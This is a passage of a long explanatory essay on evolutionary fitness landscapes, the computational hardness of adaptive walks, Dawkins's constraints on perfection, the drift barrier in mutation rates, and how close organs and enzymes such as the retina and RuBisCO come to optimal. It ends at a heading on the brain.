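The number of peaks is a poor guide to how easily a population can climb. Srivastava and colleagues compare two standard families of model landscapes. In one, each gene interacts with only a few others and there are relatively few peaks. But certain pairs of genes show reciprocal sign epistasis regardless of the state of the other genes, and these pairs block every long uphill path. In the other, fitness is random apart from an overall slope towards one genotype. Even a slight slope makes that genotype reachable from far away.

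A peak's basin is the set of genotypes from which some uphill path leads to it. Basins can overlap, because a genotype often has several fitter neighbours that lead to different peaks. In the DHFR landscape, 47.5% of genotypes had an uphill path to every one of the 74 high peaks, while the typical low peak had a basin of just 28 genotypes. Populations that start in a peak's large basin may still miss it, because they can follow an uphill path to a different peak. Li and Zhang found that higher peaks tended to have larger basins in every landscape they examined, including those where most walks ended on low peaks.

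Extra dimensions also help, because they give each genotype more neighbours, any of which may be fitter. If fitness values are random, a genotype with n neighbours has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being a peak. That chance is 1 in 4 on the cube, 1 in 28 for nine DNA letters and 1 in 3,001 for a gene of 1,000 letters. The number of peaks still grows with sequence length, because the number of genotypes grows much faster than this chance falls.

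Additional genes can also provide detours, as C did on the cube. Detours made little difference for DHFR, where the shortest uphill path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if nothing had been in the way. In simulations that Srivastava and colleagues describe, allowing more variants at each position opened more uphill paths to the highest peak but even more to other peaks.

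Many mutations change the genotype without changing the phenotype. For example, many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape. If single mutations connect these sequences, they form a neutral network, and a population can drift across it without losing fitness. Each part of the network has different neighbours, so the population can reach improvements that were not one mutation away from where it started.

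Li and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this idea. Researchers let *E. coli* accumulate mutations in the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, removing those that spoiled the yellow fluorescence, and then selected for green. The populations with this hidden variation evolved green fluorescence faster than populations without it, and reached higher fitness. But a population can also drift along a neutral network for a long time without reaching a peak. In one computer model of evolving body shapes, 32% of adaptive walks were still moving after a million steps, and the rest had stopped at a local peak.

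Genetic drift can carry a small population across a valley, as Wright proposed, but it also makes the population less responsive to small advantages. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* examines this trade-off in eight measured landscapes. Larger populations generally reached a higher first peak, but in two of the landscapes a medium-sized population did best. Large populations can also cross a valley without most of their members ever entering it. A harmful mutant's lineage can survive in small numbers long enough for one descendant to gain a second mutation, and the two mutations together may make that descendant fitter than the original type. Its own descendants can then spread through the population.

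A population can leave a peak when its environment changes, because a genotype that is the best in its neighbourhood under one set of conditions may have fitter neighbours under another. Srivastava and colleagues report a simulation in which a changing landscape helped sexual populations escape local peaks. The peak a population has already reached can also affect how it evolves after a change. Papkou and colleagues note that some of the high peaks in their landscape also give resistance to a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, while at least one does not. If doctors switched to the modified drug, two populations that had adapted equally well to trimethoprim could evolve in different directions.

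### Searching without a slope

All these measurements concern genes that already do something useful. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues asked how long evolution needs to find a new function if nothing short of that function gives any advantage. In their model, the search succeeds once a population's DNA sequence differs from an ideal sequence in no more than a certain fraction of positions. Sequences outside this target area all have the same fitness, so mutations there spread only by drift.

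The search time depends on whether that fraction is above or below three quarters. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the ideal at about three quarters of its positions. If only half the positions are wrong, half of random mutations hit a correct position and spoil it. The other half hit a wrong position, but only one of the three possible changes there corrects it. The sequence is therefore three times as likely to move away from the ideal (1/2) as towards it (1/6). These chances are equal only when three quarters of the positions are wrong.

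If the target area extends that far out, drift finds it in a time that grows only as a power of the sequence's length. If the target area is any smaller, mutation keeps carrying sequences away from it, and the expected time grows exponentially with length. Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters, about the average for bacteria, works as long as at least half of its letters are right. About 10⁵³⁸ sequences would work, but that is only one in 10⁶⁴ of all sequences, and a random walk needs on the order of 10⁶⁴ steps to hit one. Bacteria dividing every 20 to 30 minutes for 3.5 billion years would go through only about 10¹⁴ generations.

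Chatterjee and colleagues also rule out several shortcuts. Starting a few mutations from the target still leaves the expected time infeasibly long, because most walks miss the target and drift away. Running many searches in parallel does not help if they all start far away. Recombination shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length, which is far too little.

A local search can succeed if it starts close to its target and starts again many times. Suppose gene duplication keeps producing copies of a gene that are three mutations away from a useful new sequence. In a gene of 1,000 letters, the chance that the next three mutations are the right ones is 3/3,000 × 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 billion. Most copies will drift away, but bacteria can make billions of attempts. If the gene were twice as long, they would need eight times as many. In the search from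 far away, doubling the length would square the number of steps, from about 10⁶⁴ to about 10¹²⁸. Chatterjee and colleagues call this repeated supply of nearby starting points a regeneration process. It gives a mathematical reason why evolution so often makes new genes from copies of old ones.

The argument depends heavily on the landscape being flat. If a slope extends far enough from the target, selection can overcome mutation's tendency to carry sequences away. Chatterjee and colleagues derive a similar threshold for one kind of sloping landscape, but experiments have to determine how far real slopes extend. The DHFR data contain both flat ground and slopes. Most variants did not work at all, but the working ones formed a densely connected region with many uphill paths.

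Sequences that perform some useful functions may also be common enough for a random search to find them. In 1993 Bartel and Szostak made about 10¹⁵ RNA molecules, each with a random stretch of 220 letters, and isolated some that could join two pieces of RNA. They sampled only about one in 10¹¹⁷ of the possible sequences, so molecules with this ability cannot be extremely rare. Chatterjee and colleagues accept the result but doubt that abundance can generally explain how a search finds long functional sequences.

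### Uphill paths that are too long

Even when a continuous slope leads to a peak, a population may take too many steps to reach it. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, challenges the usual assumption among biologists, including Wright, that a population reaches the nearest peak fairly quickly. He calls a fitness landscape hard if a population cannot reach even a local peak in a feasible number of steps.

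An uphill path can be much longer than the number of genes because a population may gain a mutation, lose it and gain it again. On the cube, it gained C and later lost it. With more genes, such reversals can trigger one another. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, construct a landscape from a chain of blocks with eight genes each. A single block takes 10 steps to reach its peak. If we add a second block, it takes four steps and thereby sets off the first block's whole ascent. When that ends, the second block can take four more steps, which make the first block climb all the way back to its starting state. Two final steps then complete the path. Every further block does the same to the entire chain before it, so each one doubles the length of the path and adds 10:

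steps with m blocks = 2 × (steps with m − 1 blocks) + 10 = 10 × (2ᵐ − 1)

| Blocks | Genes | Steps to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 30 |
| 15 | 120 | 327,670 |
| 60 | 480 | about 10¹⁹ |

At one step per second, the path in the last row would take more than 20 times the age of the universe. Every step on it raises fitness, and from the chosen starting point only one beneficial mutation is available at each step, so an adaptive walk cannot take a shorter route.

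In some of Kaznatcheev's earlier examples, a short uphill path exists, but selection is likely to miss it. These landscapes have a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, so they are not rugged in the usual sense. Srivastava and colleagues quote his calculation that, on one such landscape with just 120 genes, a population would need longer than the time since the Big Bang to reach the peak, even if a new mutation spread through the population every second.

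How hard a landscape is to search depends on how the genes interact. Suppose we draw a line between every two genes that affect each other's contribution to fitness. If the lines form no loops, an uphill path on d genes has at most d(d + 1)/2 steps, which is 7,260 for 120 genes. Kaznatcheev and Volgering measure how tangled a network of these lines is by its pathwidth. To find it, we arrange the genes in a row of overlapping groups, so that genes that interact share a group and each gene appears only in consecutive groups. The pathwidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes this group as small as possible.

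Kaznatcheev and Volgering's landscape has a pathwidth of three, so groups of four genes are enough to make every uphill path from some starting point long. The earlier sparse networks they examined with this property had a pathwidth of at least four. They conjecture that slightly simpler networks always offer a short uphill path. They also point out that a computer can efficiently find the highest peak of a landscape with a small pathwidth if it uses the structure of the whole network, so the problem is hard only for a method that has to improve at every step.

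Nobody knows whether hard landscapes occur in nature. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real evolution from these constructions, which come from computer science and grossly simplify the biology. How drift would affect such long paths is also unknown. Kaznatcheev himself says experiments will have to show how common hard landscapes are. The DHFR walks were short, but nine DNA letters are too few to show how path length grows with the number of genes.

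### Bacteria and digital organisms

In *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, Kaznatcheev (2020) shows that on a hard landscape, the fitness advantage of the available mutations must shrink more slowly than exponentially over time, following a power law. He notes that long-term evolution experiments have found a similar pattern.

The best known of these experiments began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor. The populations live on a small daily ration of glucose and go through six or seven generations a day. Lenski's group regularly freezes samples, which it can revive and grow in competition with their descendants. In 2013 the group reported that after 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than the ancestor in direct competition and were still improving. A power law, which has no upper limit,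 fitted the measurements better than a curve that levels off.

The bacteria may be on a hard landscape, but an easy but very large one could produce the same curve. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, so each genotype has nearly 14 million neighbours. Lenski's group could explain the power law by assuming that beneficial mutations compete with one another and that each one reduces the benefit of the next.

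After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations also began to feed on citrate, a compound in the growth medium that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. When the researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population, the ability evolved again mostly in samples from later generations, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely. The decisive mutation duplicated an existing transport gene and placed the copy next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen.

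In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a system in which computer programs reproduce and evolve, to test how much a complex ability depends on earlier steps. Programs that could perform logical operations on binary numbers received extra computing time, so they reproduced faster. The most difficult operation, EQU, finds the positions at which two numbers have the same digit. The shortest program the researchers could write for it needed 19 instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded eight simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU.

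The first programs that could perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also relied on many earlier mutations that their ancestors had accumulated. No particular stepping stone was essential in Avida, and populations reached EQU by different routes, some of which included mutations that were harmful when they first appeared. But the researchers had chosen the rewards, so they could not show that nature supplies similar stepping stones for eyes or brains. Shulman and Bostrom's premise that intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution assumes that nature supplied them for intelligence.

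## Why does natural selection leave organisms short of the best design?

An organism can fall short of the best design in two ways. It may leave fewer offspring than some other possible organism would in its place, which means evolution has failed to maximise fitness. Or it may have about the highest fitness possible and still not be as fast, tough or clever as an engineer would like. These two shortfalls have different causes, though people often confuse them.

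In *Constraints on Perfection*, a chapter of his 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*, Dawkins listed six reasons why biologists should not expect perfect animals. The list includes local peaks and several other causes of low fitness. Most of it has held up, but one item, the resources that adaptations require, can make a design fall short of an engineer's standards without lowering fitness below its maximum. Dawkins also left out the limit that genetic drift places on every population.

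### Inherited layouts

Dawkins imagines engineers who have to turn a propeller engine into a jet engine one screw or rivet at a time. The aeroplane must fly after every change, and each version must be better than the last. Natural selection works under much the same rule, so an old layout can persist long after it has stopped making sense.

The best-known example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the larynx, or voice box. Its fibres leave the brain in a larger nerve, run down the neck into the chest, loop around a large artery near the heart and return to the larynx. The detour is short in humans, but in the tallest giraffes, whose necks are 2.4 metres long, *A Monument of Inefficiency* (2011) puts the whole path at nearly 5 metres. A neighbouring nerve that controls the throat takes a direct route of less than a metre.

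The detour begins in the embryo, where the nerve forms behind the arteries while the head and heart are still close together. When the neck develops and the heart moves down into the chest, the arteries drag the nerve along. All living four-limbed vertebrates share this arrangement, so giraffes inherited it from ancestors with hardly any neck. As their necks lengthened, each extra centimetre of nerve was only a very small disadvantage.

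Dawkins supposed that a major mutation might reroute the nerve, but only by upsetting early development. Human anatomy suggests that even this may be too optimistic. In fewer than 1% of people, the right-hand nerve runs straight to the larynx because the artery to the right arm has formed in an unusual place and does not pull the nerve down. Their left-hand nerve still loops. A direct left-hand nerve occurs in about 0.04% of people, all with mirror-reversed organs, and their right-hand nerve loops instead. No known variant straightens both nerves, so selection has no such variant to favor, even if a shorter route would help.

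The detour may be less of a disadvantage to a giraffe than its length suggests. Larger and better insulated fibres partly make up for the distance by carrying signals faster. The nerve also supplies the windpipe and the gullet, as *Speaking the same anatomical language* describes, so some of its branches have to run along the neck anyway. An engineer would still have given the larynx its own short branch.

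In *Evolution and Tinkering*, Jacob (1977) argued that such layouts arise because evolution works much more like a tinkerer than an engineer. An engineer has a plan, along with materials and machines made for the job, while a tinkerer has no particular plan and makes something workable out of whatever is lying around, such as a radio cabinet from a broken chair. Following the biologist Ernst Mayr, Jacob described how fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured pouches in the gullet, which became lungs.

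Natural selection modifies the parts a lineage already has, so lineages that start with different parts can end up with different designs. Losos (2017), in *Natural Selection*, compares dolphins, which swim with their tails, to penguins, which swim with their wings. Birds have no long bony tail that selection could have turned into a paddle, but the penguin's ancestors already had wings for flying.

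Jacob's last example, the human brain, relies on an account that comparative anatomists have since rejected. Drawing on the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, he described a new thinking brain on top of an old emotional one, and compared this arrangement to a jet engine on a horse cart. But fish and reptiles have counterparts of the main divisions of our brain, and evolution mostly enlarged and rewired these parts instead of adding new ones on top.

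### Missing variation and changed environments

A population can also fail to improve because the right mutations never occur. In Lande's equation, a trait with no heritable variation stays the same however strongly selection favours a change. Dawkins gives the example of cattle. Breeders have altered their milk yield, size, horns and temperament, and dairy farmers would gain a great deal from cows that bore mostly female calves. Every attempt to breed such cows had failed, apparently because the variation did not exist. (Dairy farmers now get the same result without breeding for it. Sperm that produce females contain about 4% more DNA, so a machine can sort them from the rest.)

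The giraffe's neck may be another case. It has only seven vertebrae, like the necks of nearly all mammals, while a swan's has 25. Losos thinks more bones would probably make the giraffe's neck more flexible, but selection could only lengthen the existing seven. Nobody knows for sure why nearly all mammals have seven.

A mutation can also arise too late to be useful. Dawkins imagines that the ancestors of bats might eventually have evolved feathers, and assumes for the sake of argument that feathers make better wings than skin does. If mutations for skin flaps came first, the animals would already have had fairly good wings when the first crude feathers appeared, and switching would have made them worse fliers. He admits the example is fanciful, but the supply of mutations does affect how fast populations adapt. W. W. Norton's *Constraints on What Natural Selection Can Achieve* reports that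 in some of Lenski's experiments with *E. coli*, the rate of adaptation was proportional to the supply of new variation.

Organisms may also be adapted to conditions that have since changed. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when it senses danger, which protects it from predators but not from cars. Dawkins repeated the theory that moths circle lamps because they steer at a fixed angle to the Moon and so spiral into any nearer light. In 2024 Fabian and colleagues used high-speed cameras to film insects around lamps, and found instead that the insects turn their backs towards the light. Under a night sky this keeps them upright, but near a lamp it traps them in circles. On either account, the behaviour worked well until people made artificial lights.

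A time lag is harder to establish when nobody observed the change. Gannets normally lay one egg, but they can raise two chicks if an experimenter adds an egg to the nest. The ornithologist David Lack suggested that the one-egg habit evolved when food was scarcer. Dawkins finds this plausible and testable. But parents who raise two chicks may die sooner or breed less often afterwards, in which case one egg could be the best number.

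### Selfish genes and parasites

Most genes spread by helping their organism reproduce, but some spread at its expense. A male mouse with one copy of the t haplotype, a block of linked genes, produces some sperm with the block and some without, and the block damages those without it. As a result, about 90% of his young inherit it instead of half. While the block is rare, it can spread even if it reduces the number of young that carrier males father by as much as 44%, because 90% of the remaining 56% is still half the normal number. It doesn't take over, because mice with two copies die before birth or, if male, are sterile.

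Ordinary inheritance can also keep a population below its best possible fitness. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose people with one copy have a fitness of 1, those with none 0.9 and those with two 0.2. Selection then holds the sickle variant at about 11% of all copies of the gene, and average fitness at 0.91. Average fitness would be 1 if everyone had exactly one copy, but on average only half the children of two such people inherit exactly one.

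Parasites create a different problem, because they evolve too. Robins have mistakenly raised young cuckoos for many generations. If robins become better at recognising foreign eggs, cuckoos whose eggs look more like robins' eggs gain an advantage. Selection is also stronger on cuckoos, because every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that all fooled their hosts, while many robins never meet a cuckoo.

The robin's mistake may not even lower its fitness, given what it can perceive. Suppose cuckoos lay in 2% of nests. A robin that threw out every odd-looking egg would protect its brood, but it would also throw out some of its own eggs. If it lost more than 2% of its young this way, it would do better to accept every egg. Dawkins makes a similar point about hazards that do not evolve, such as branches that look sound but snap. Selection can fit an animal's behaviour to average conditions, but not to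 each branch.

### The drift barrier

A mutation can improve the body and still have so small an effect on fitness that it spreads or disappears by chance. Dawkins discussed genetic drift mainly as a way off a local peak. He set aside the debate over neutral mutations because mutations that don't affect the body don't matter to someone who studies bodies, but that reason doesn't apply to a mutation that improves the body.

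Even a mutation with a fairly large advantage will probably be lost by chance. In a sexual population of constant size, each copy of a gene leaves an average of one copy in the next generation. A new mutation with a 1% advantage leaves an average of 1.01. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, there is a 36% chance that the mutation leaves no copies and disappears after a single generation. If it survives, it faces a similar risk in each generation until it becomes common.

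In 1962 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the probability that a new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation:

fixation probability = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here s is the advantage from one copy of the mutation (two copies give twice as much), N is the number of breeding individuals, and e is about 2.718. In a large population the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the probability is close to 2s. For a 1% advantage it is 1.98%, so chance eliminates about 98% of such mutations. Dawkins cites a calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane that a rare mutation with an advantage of one in a thousand needs only a few thousand generations to spread through a population. That applies only to the mutations that succeed in spreading, and about 99.8% of mutations with this advantage disappear first.

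A mutation with no effect on fitness has a fixation probability of 1/(2N), because it starts as one of 2N copies of the gene. We can therefore measure the power of selection by how far it moves a mutation's chances away from that figure. The simple formula assumes that N equals the effective population size, written Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would undergo the same amount of drift as the real one. On that assumption, Kimura's formula gives these results:

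| Size of the effect on fitness | Fixation of a beneficial mutation, compared with a neutral one | Fixation of an equally harmful mutation |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth of 1/(2Nₑ) | 1.1 times as likely | 0.9 times as likely |
| 1/(2Nₑ) | 2.3 times | 0.3 times |
| ten times 1/(2Nₑ) | 20 times | 0.00000004 times |

Harmful mutations almost never become fixed if they reduce fitness by much more than 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size. When mutations have effects much smaller than this, selection hardly distinguishes good ones from bad. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls the resulting limit the drift barrier. In *The Population-genetic Environment* (2012), he applies it to the accuracy with which cells copy DNA, which selection can no longer improve once the benefit of further improvement is smaller than 1/(2Nₑ). The same reasoning applies to any trait that improves by ever smaller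 steps.

The barrier is much higher for humans than for bacteria. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (Liu and Zhang, 2021) uses an effective population size of about 10,000 for humans and 400 million for *E. coli*. The human figure is far below the number of people alive because it reflects a long history of smaller populations. The threshold for humans is therefore one in 20,000, or one extra child for every 10,000 carriers if people have two surviving children on average. Bacteria have only one copy of each gene, so their threshold is 1/Nₑ, or one in 400 million. Selection in *E. coli* can act on differences 20,000 times smaller than in humans.

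Large animals tend to have small populations, so selection is worse at refining small details in the lineages with the largest brains than in bacteria.

### Mutation rates as a test

Copying accuracy is a good trait for testing the drift barrier, because biologists can measure it in almost any organism. Far more mutations are harmful than beneficial, so greater accuracy should nearly always help, but by less and less as errors become rare. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates a variant that causes extra mutations from most of the mutations it has caused. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that, by Lynch's estimate, the variant's disadvantage is therefore about equal to the harm from one generation's extra mutations.

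Suppose each child has an average of two new harmful mutations, each of which lowers fitness by 0.1%. A variant that prevented 1% of these mutations would have an advantage of 2 × 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 50,000. This is too small for selection to favour the variant effectively in humans. In a population as large as that of *E. coli*, the same advantage would be thousands of times above the threshold for effective selection.

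Species with small effective populations should therefore have higher mutation rates, and they generally do. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues give rates per DNA letter per generation in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, ranging from 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in humans to 7.6 × 10⁻¹² in the single-celled *Tetrahymena*, a 1,600-fold difference. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) found that the rate falls as effective population size rises. It also falls as the amount of coding DNA rises, which makes sense because more coding DNA means more places where a mutation can do harm.

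One weakness of this evidence is that researchers usually estimate effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate. If they overestimate the rate, they will underestimate the population size, which exaggerates the trend. But such errors could hardly produce a difference of more than a thousandfold.

The pattern is much less clear among animals. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, collected direct measurements of mutation rates and found that nearly all fell between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, although generation times varied a thousandfold. They discuss a possible explanation that still involves drift. Long-lived animals usually have small populations, which weakens selection. But if a faulty repair gene adds mutations every year, it does more damage before a long-lived animal breeds,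 which strengthens selection against it, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

Liu and Zhang challenge the drift-barrier explanation more directly. They grew 96 lines of yeast for about 1,500 generations and repeatedly restarted each line from a single cell, so that mutations could build up almost without selection. If selection had already pushed the mutation rate down to the drift barrier, random mutations should nearly always have raised it. Of the 44 lines they could compare with the original yeast, 19 had significantly higher rates, but 13 had significantly lower ones, and ten of those had fallen by at least half. Deleting a single gene also nearly halved the rate.

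Liu and Zhang estimate that the mutation rate is more than 3,000 times higher than the drift barrier in yeast and about 20 times higher in humans. Mutation rates also vary far less among natural yeast strains than they would if they were free to drift, so Liu and Zhang conclude that selection opposes decreases in the mutation rate as well as increases.

Copying a genome more accurately might take more time or energy, or a higher mutation rate might help by supplying beneficial mutations. Lafond and colleagues find that the only well-supported examples of accuracy having such a drawback come from RNA viruses, so the explanation for yeast is still uncertain. They describe the drift barrier as the dominant theory but note that it leaves much of the variation in mutation rates unexplained.

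Kimura's formula still describes a limit on selection for any trait. The dispute is over how often organisms reach that limit. If more accurate copying would reduce fitness in other ways, yeast's mutation rate may be a good compromise, and yeast may be close to its maximum fitness even though it could copy its DNA more accurately.

### High fitness and good engineering

Compromises like this are common in biology. A giraffe's heart has to pump blood to a head that can be more than two metres above it, and each metre requires an additional 77 mmHg of blood pressure. Seymour and Snelling calculate that the heart's main pumping chamber uses about 16% of a giraffe's resting energy, compared with 9% in a typical mammal of the same weight with a shorter neck. An engineer who wanted efficient circulation would shorten the neck, but that would lower the giraffe's fitness if the long neck brings enough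 extra food or matings to make up for the energy used in pumping.

Trade-offs therefore do not belong with the other items on Dawkins's list. Time lags, missing variation and drift can all keep fitness below its maximum, whereas a trade-off means only that an animal with the highest possible fitness will still do badly by some other measure. High fitness also does not require complexity. Wolfram remarks in *A New Kind of Science* that if the best organism is the one with the most offspring, viruses and single-celled organisms already do very well.

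Intelligence requires a lot of energy and time. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of resting energy, and children take many years to grow up. Suppose a mutation makes an animal clever enough to raise 5% more young in each breeding season, but delays its first season by a year. If 10% of the animals die each year, a tenth of the animals that would have bred die during the extra year. In a population of steady size, the mutation therefore multiplies average lifetime offspring by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945. Selection removes it, even when there is no local peak, no lack of variation and no drift.

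Dawkins describes a wasp that may have stayed less clever for a similar reason. Female digger wasps of one species stock burrows with paralysed insects called katydids for their young. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow without knowing it, and they fight when they meet. Each seems to fight for a time proportional to the number of katydids she caught herself, though the winner gets all the katydids in the burrow. A wasp that could count them all would make better decisions. Dawkins suggests that the drawbacks of this ability would outweigh its benefits, because such fights are fairly rare.

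A related wasp that looks after several burrows at once does check their contents, but only once, in the morning, and she ignores any changes experimenters make later in the day. This fits the idea that checking has drawbacks, although nobody had measured them.

Experiments with guppies provide more direct evidence. In 2013 Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding some lines for larger brains and others for smaller ones. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9% bigger, and females from those lines did better on a test of telling numbers apart. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. In a later experiment in artificial streams with a predator, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males had no such advantage. Whether a larger brain raises a guppy's fitness therefore depends on its sex and on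 what else lives in the stream, whereas an engineer who only wanted cleverer guppies would choose the larger brain regardless of either.

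## How close to the best possible do organisms and brains come?

To measure how far an organism falls short of the best possible, we need to know what the best possible is. In 1979 the American biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues assumed organisms had reached it. Their main image was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangles between the arches that hold up a dome. Any dome on arches leaves such gaps, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin charged that biologists split an animal into traits, invent a purpose for each one, and invent another if the first fails. If a trait still looks poor, the biologists blame a trade-off with some other trait, so no observation could count against their method.

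Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that an optimality model tests a stated claim about what an animal can do, what it gains and what limits it, not whether nature is optimal. In Parker's work on dung flies, for example, a male that mates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, with diminishing returns, but loses time he could spend finding another female. From measurements of both, Parker calculated that a male should stop after 41 minutes, and real males stopped after about 36.

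That prediction could have failed badly, so the reply works when researchers state a model's trade-off in advance, but not when someone adds one afterwards to excuse a bad result. So a claim that an organ is nearly optimal means little until someone specifies the limit.

### Parts near a limit

The rods in our eyes, which we use in dim light, can respond to the smallest possible amount of light, a single photon. In 1942 Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne found that people could see a flash when their rods absorbed only 5 to 14 photons. The flash covered about 500 rods, so hardly any rod could have absorbed two, and one photon must be enough to trigger a rod. The eye as a whole does worse, because about nine in ten of the 54 to 148 photons that reached the front of the eye never triggered a rod.

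ATP synthase uses a tiny rotor to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. When experimenters ran part of the enzyme in reverse, so that it used up ATP to turn a load, nearly all the available energy went into turning the load, but only when the load had almost stopped the rotor. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) links the efficiency of such molecular motors to their use of the random motion of molecules. Other steps between glucose and ATP lose more energy, and by the usual estimates about 40% of the energy in glucose ends up in ATP.

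The genetic code looks nearly perfect or merely good, depending on the comparison. It assigns each of 64 three-letter sequences of DNA to one of 20 amino acids or to a stop signal. Similar sequences tend to stand for chemically similar amino acids, so a single wrong letter often does little harm. *Inclusion of the fitness sharing technique in an evolutionary algorithm* (Santos and Monteagudo, 2017) describes a test in which Freeland and Hurst shuffled the amino acids to make a million alternative codes. Only 114 tolerated errors better than the natural code. When the test gave different weights to two classes of copying error, only one code did better.

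But there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to shuffle 20 amino acids, so even if only one code in a million is better than the natural one, more than two trillion are better. Computer searches find them easily. One researcher put the natural code 72.7% of the way from the average random code to the best one. Santos and Monteagudo found no deep, isolated local optimum that could have trapped it there. A more likely explanation is that once cells depended on many proteins, any change to the code would have altered most of them at once.

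### Parts well short of one

Photosynthesis captures only 1 to 3% of the solar energy that reaches living things, according to Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*. Solar panels convert about 20%, but they produce electricity, whereas plants store energy as fuel. To compare like with like, Blankenship and colleagues (2011) considered panels that power a device for splitting water into hydrogen. Over a year, this combination would store roughly 10% of the sunlight, while crops typically store 1% or less. (A plant also builds and repairs itself out of its share, and the figure for panels leaves out the factory.)

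The first step of photosynthesis is highly efficient in dim light, when nearly every photon that a leaf absorbs moves an electron. Energy is lost elsewhere because chlorophyll can use only about half the energy in sunlight, and in bright sun a leaf absorbs more than its enzymes can process. Absorbing this excess light may still raise a plant's fitness, because it leaves less light for the rivals in its shade.

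Enzymes cannot work faster than molecules drift into them. Bar-Even and colleagues (2011) analysed several thousand enzymes and found that the typical one falls short of this diffusion limit by a factor of 1,000 or more. The median enzyme processes about ten molecules a second. Kell and Roberts (2026), in *How far can you go?*, list just five enzymes that biochemists consider at or near the limit.

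One reason is that speeding up a single enzyme rarely raises output much. Suppose ten enzymes in a chain share control of its output equally. Doubling the speed of one raises the output by about 5%, and making it infinitely fast would raise it by only 11%. Selection for faster enzymes therefore soon weakens.

Kell and Roberts also blame local peaks, and they suspect that almost any reaction could run near the diffusion limit, though they call this an open question. They cite laboratory evolution that made one enzyme about 1,000 times faster. That enzyme was being adapted to a step in drug manufacture, so the gain is weak evidence about how well enzymes do their natural jobs. A more relevant experiment tested all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. At one of those positions, the best versions had an amino acid that natural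 versions almost never have there. Even this result shows only that there is room for improvement, not how much, because the enzyme came from a heat-loving microbe and was tested in *E. coli*.

### The retina and RuBisCO

In the vertebrate retina, light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the rods and cones. The nerve fibres run across the front and leave through a gap, which gives each eye a blind spot. An octopus has its light-sensitive cells in front and its nerve fibres behind, so it has no blind spot. Biologists often cite the vertebrate arrangement as a mistake that selection could not undo.

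Defenders of the inverted retina point to Müller cells, long supporting cells that span the retina. Franze and colleagues (2007) found that in guinea pigs these cells carry light through the layers like optical fibres. Labin and colleagues (2014) found that they steer red and green light towards the cones, which we use in daylight, and let more blue light leak to the rods. Defenders also point out that rods and cones need constant contact with a layer of cells that recycles their pigment and digests their worn-out parts. That layer and the rich blood supply behind it would block the light if they sat in front.

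The light guides reduce the harm done by the layers in front, but they don't show that a retina with nothing in front would be worse. At the fovea, the small area we use for reading, the nerve cells are shifted to the sides, which suggests that they blur the image elsewhere. The maintenance argument is stronger because an octopus-style eye would need another way to do that maintenance, though nobody has shown that it couldn't have one. The vertebrate retina may just be a very good version of a layout that our distant ancestors happened to have.

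Plants capture carbon dioxide with the enzyme RuBisCO, which in a typical crop processes about three molecules a second. In warm conditions, roughly a quarter of its reactions use oxygen instead, which wastes energy. In 2006 Tcherkez and colleagues nevertheless argued that the RuBisCOs of all species might be "nearly perfectly optimized". Carbon dioxide and oxygen are small molecules with few features an enzyme can bind to, so RuBisCO can distinguish them only partway through the reaction, by binding tightly to the form that carbon dioxide produces. Tighter binding reduces errors but slows the next step, and the enzymes of different species seemed to follow this trade-off.

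Later data weakened the case for a trade-off between speed and accuracy in RuBisCO. Flamholz and colleagues (2019) compiled measurements of about 300 versions of the enzyme and found a much looser link between the two. Bouvier and colleagues (2021) attributed part of the remaining link to shared ancestry, since related species have similar enzymes whether or not a trade-off exists. In 2020 another group found a bacterial RuBisCO that processes 22 molecules a second, but enzymes of its type are poor at excluding oxygen, so it doesn't refute the trade-off. RuBisCO is probably fairly close to the best its chemistry allows in ordinary air. Maize gets around the problem by concentrating carbon dioxide around its RuBisCO, which suits a faster, less accurate version.

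### The brain's speed and power

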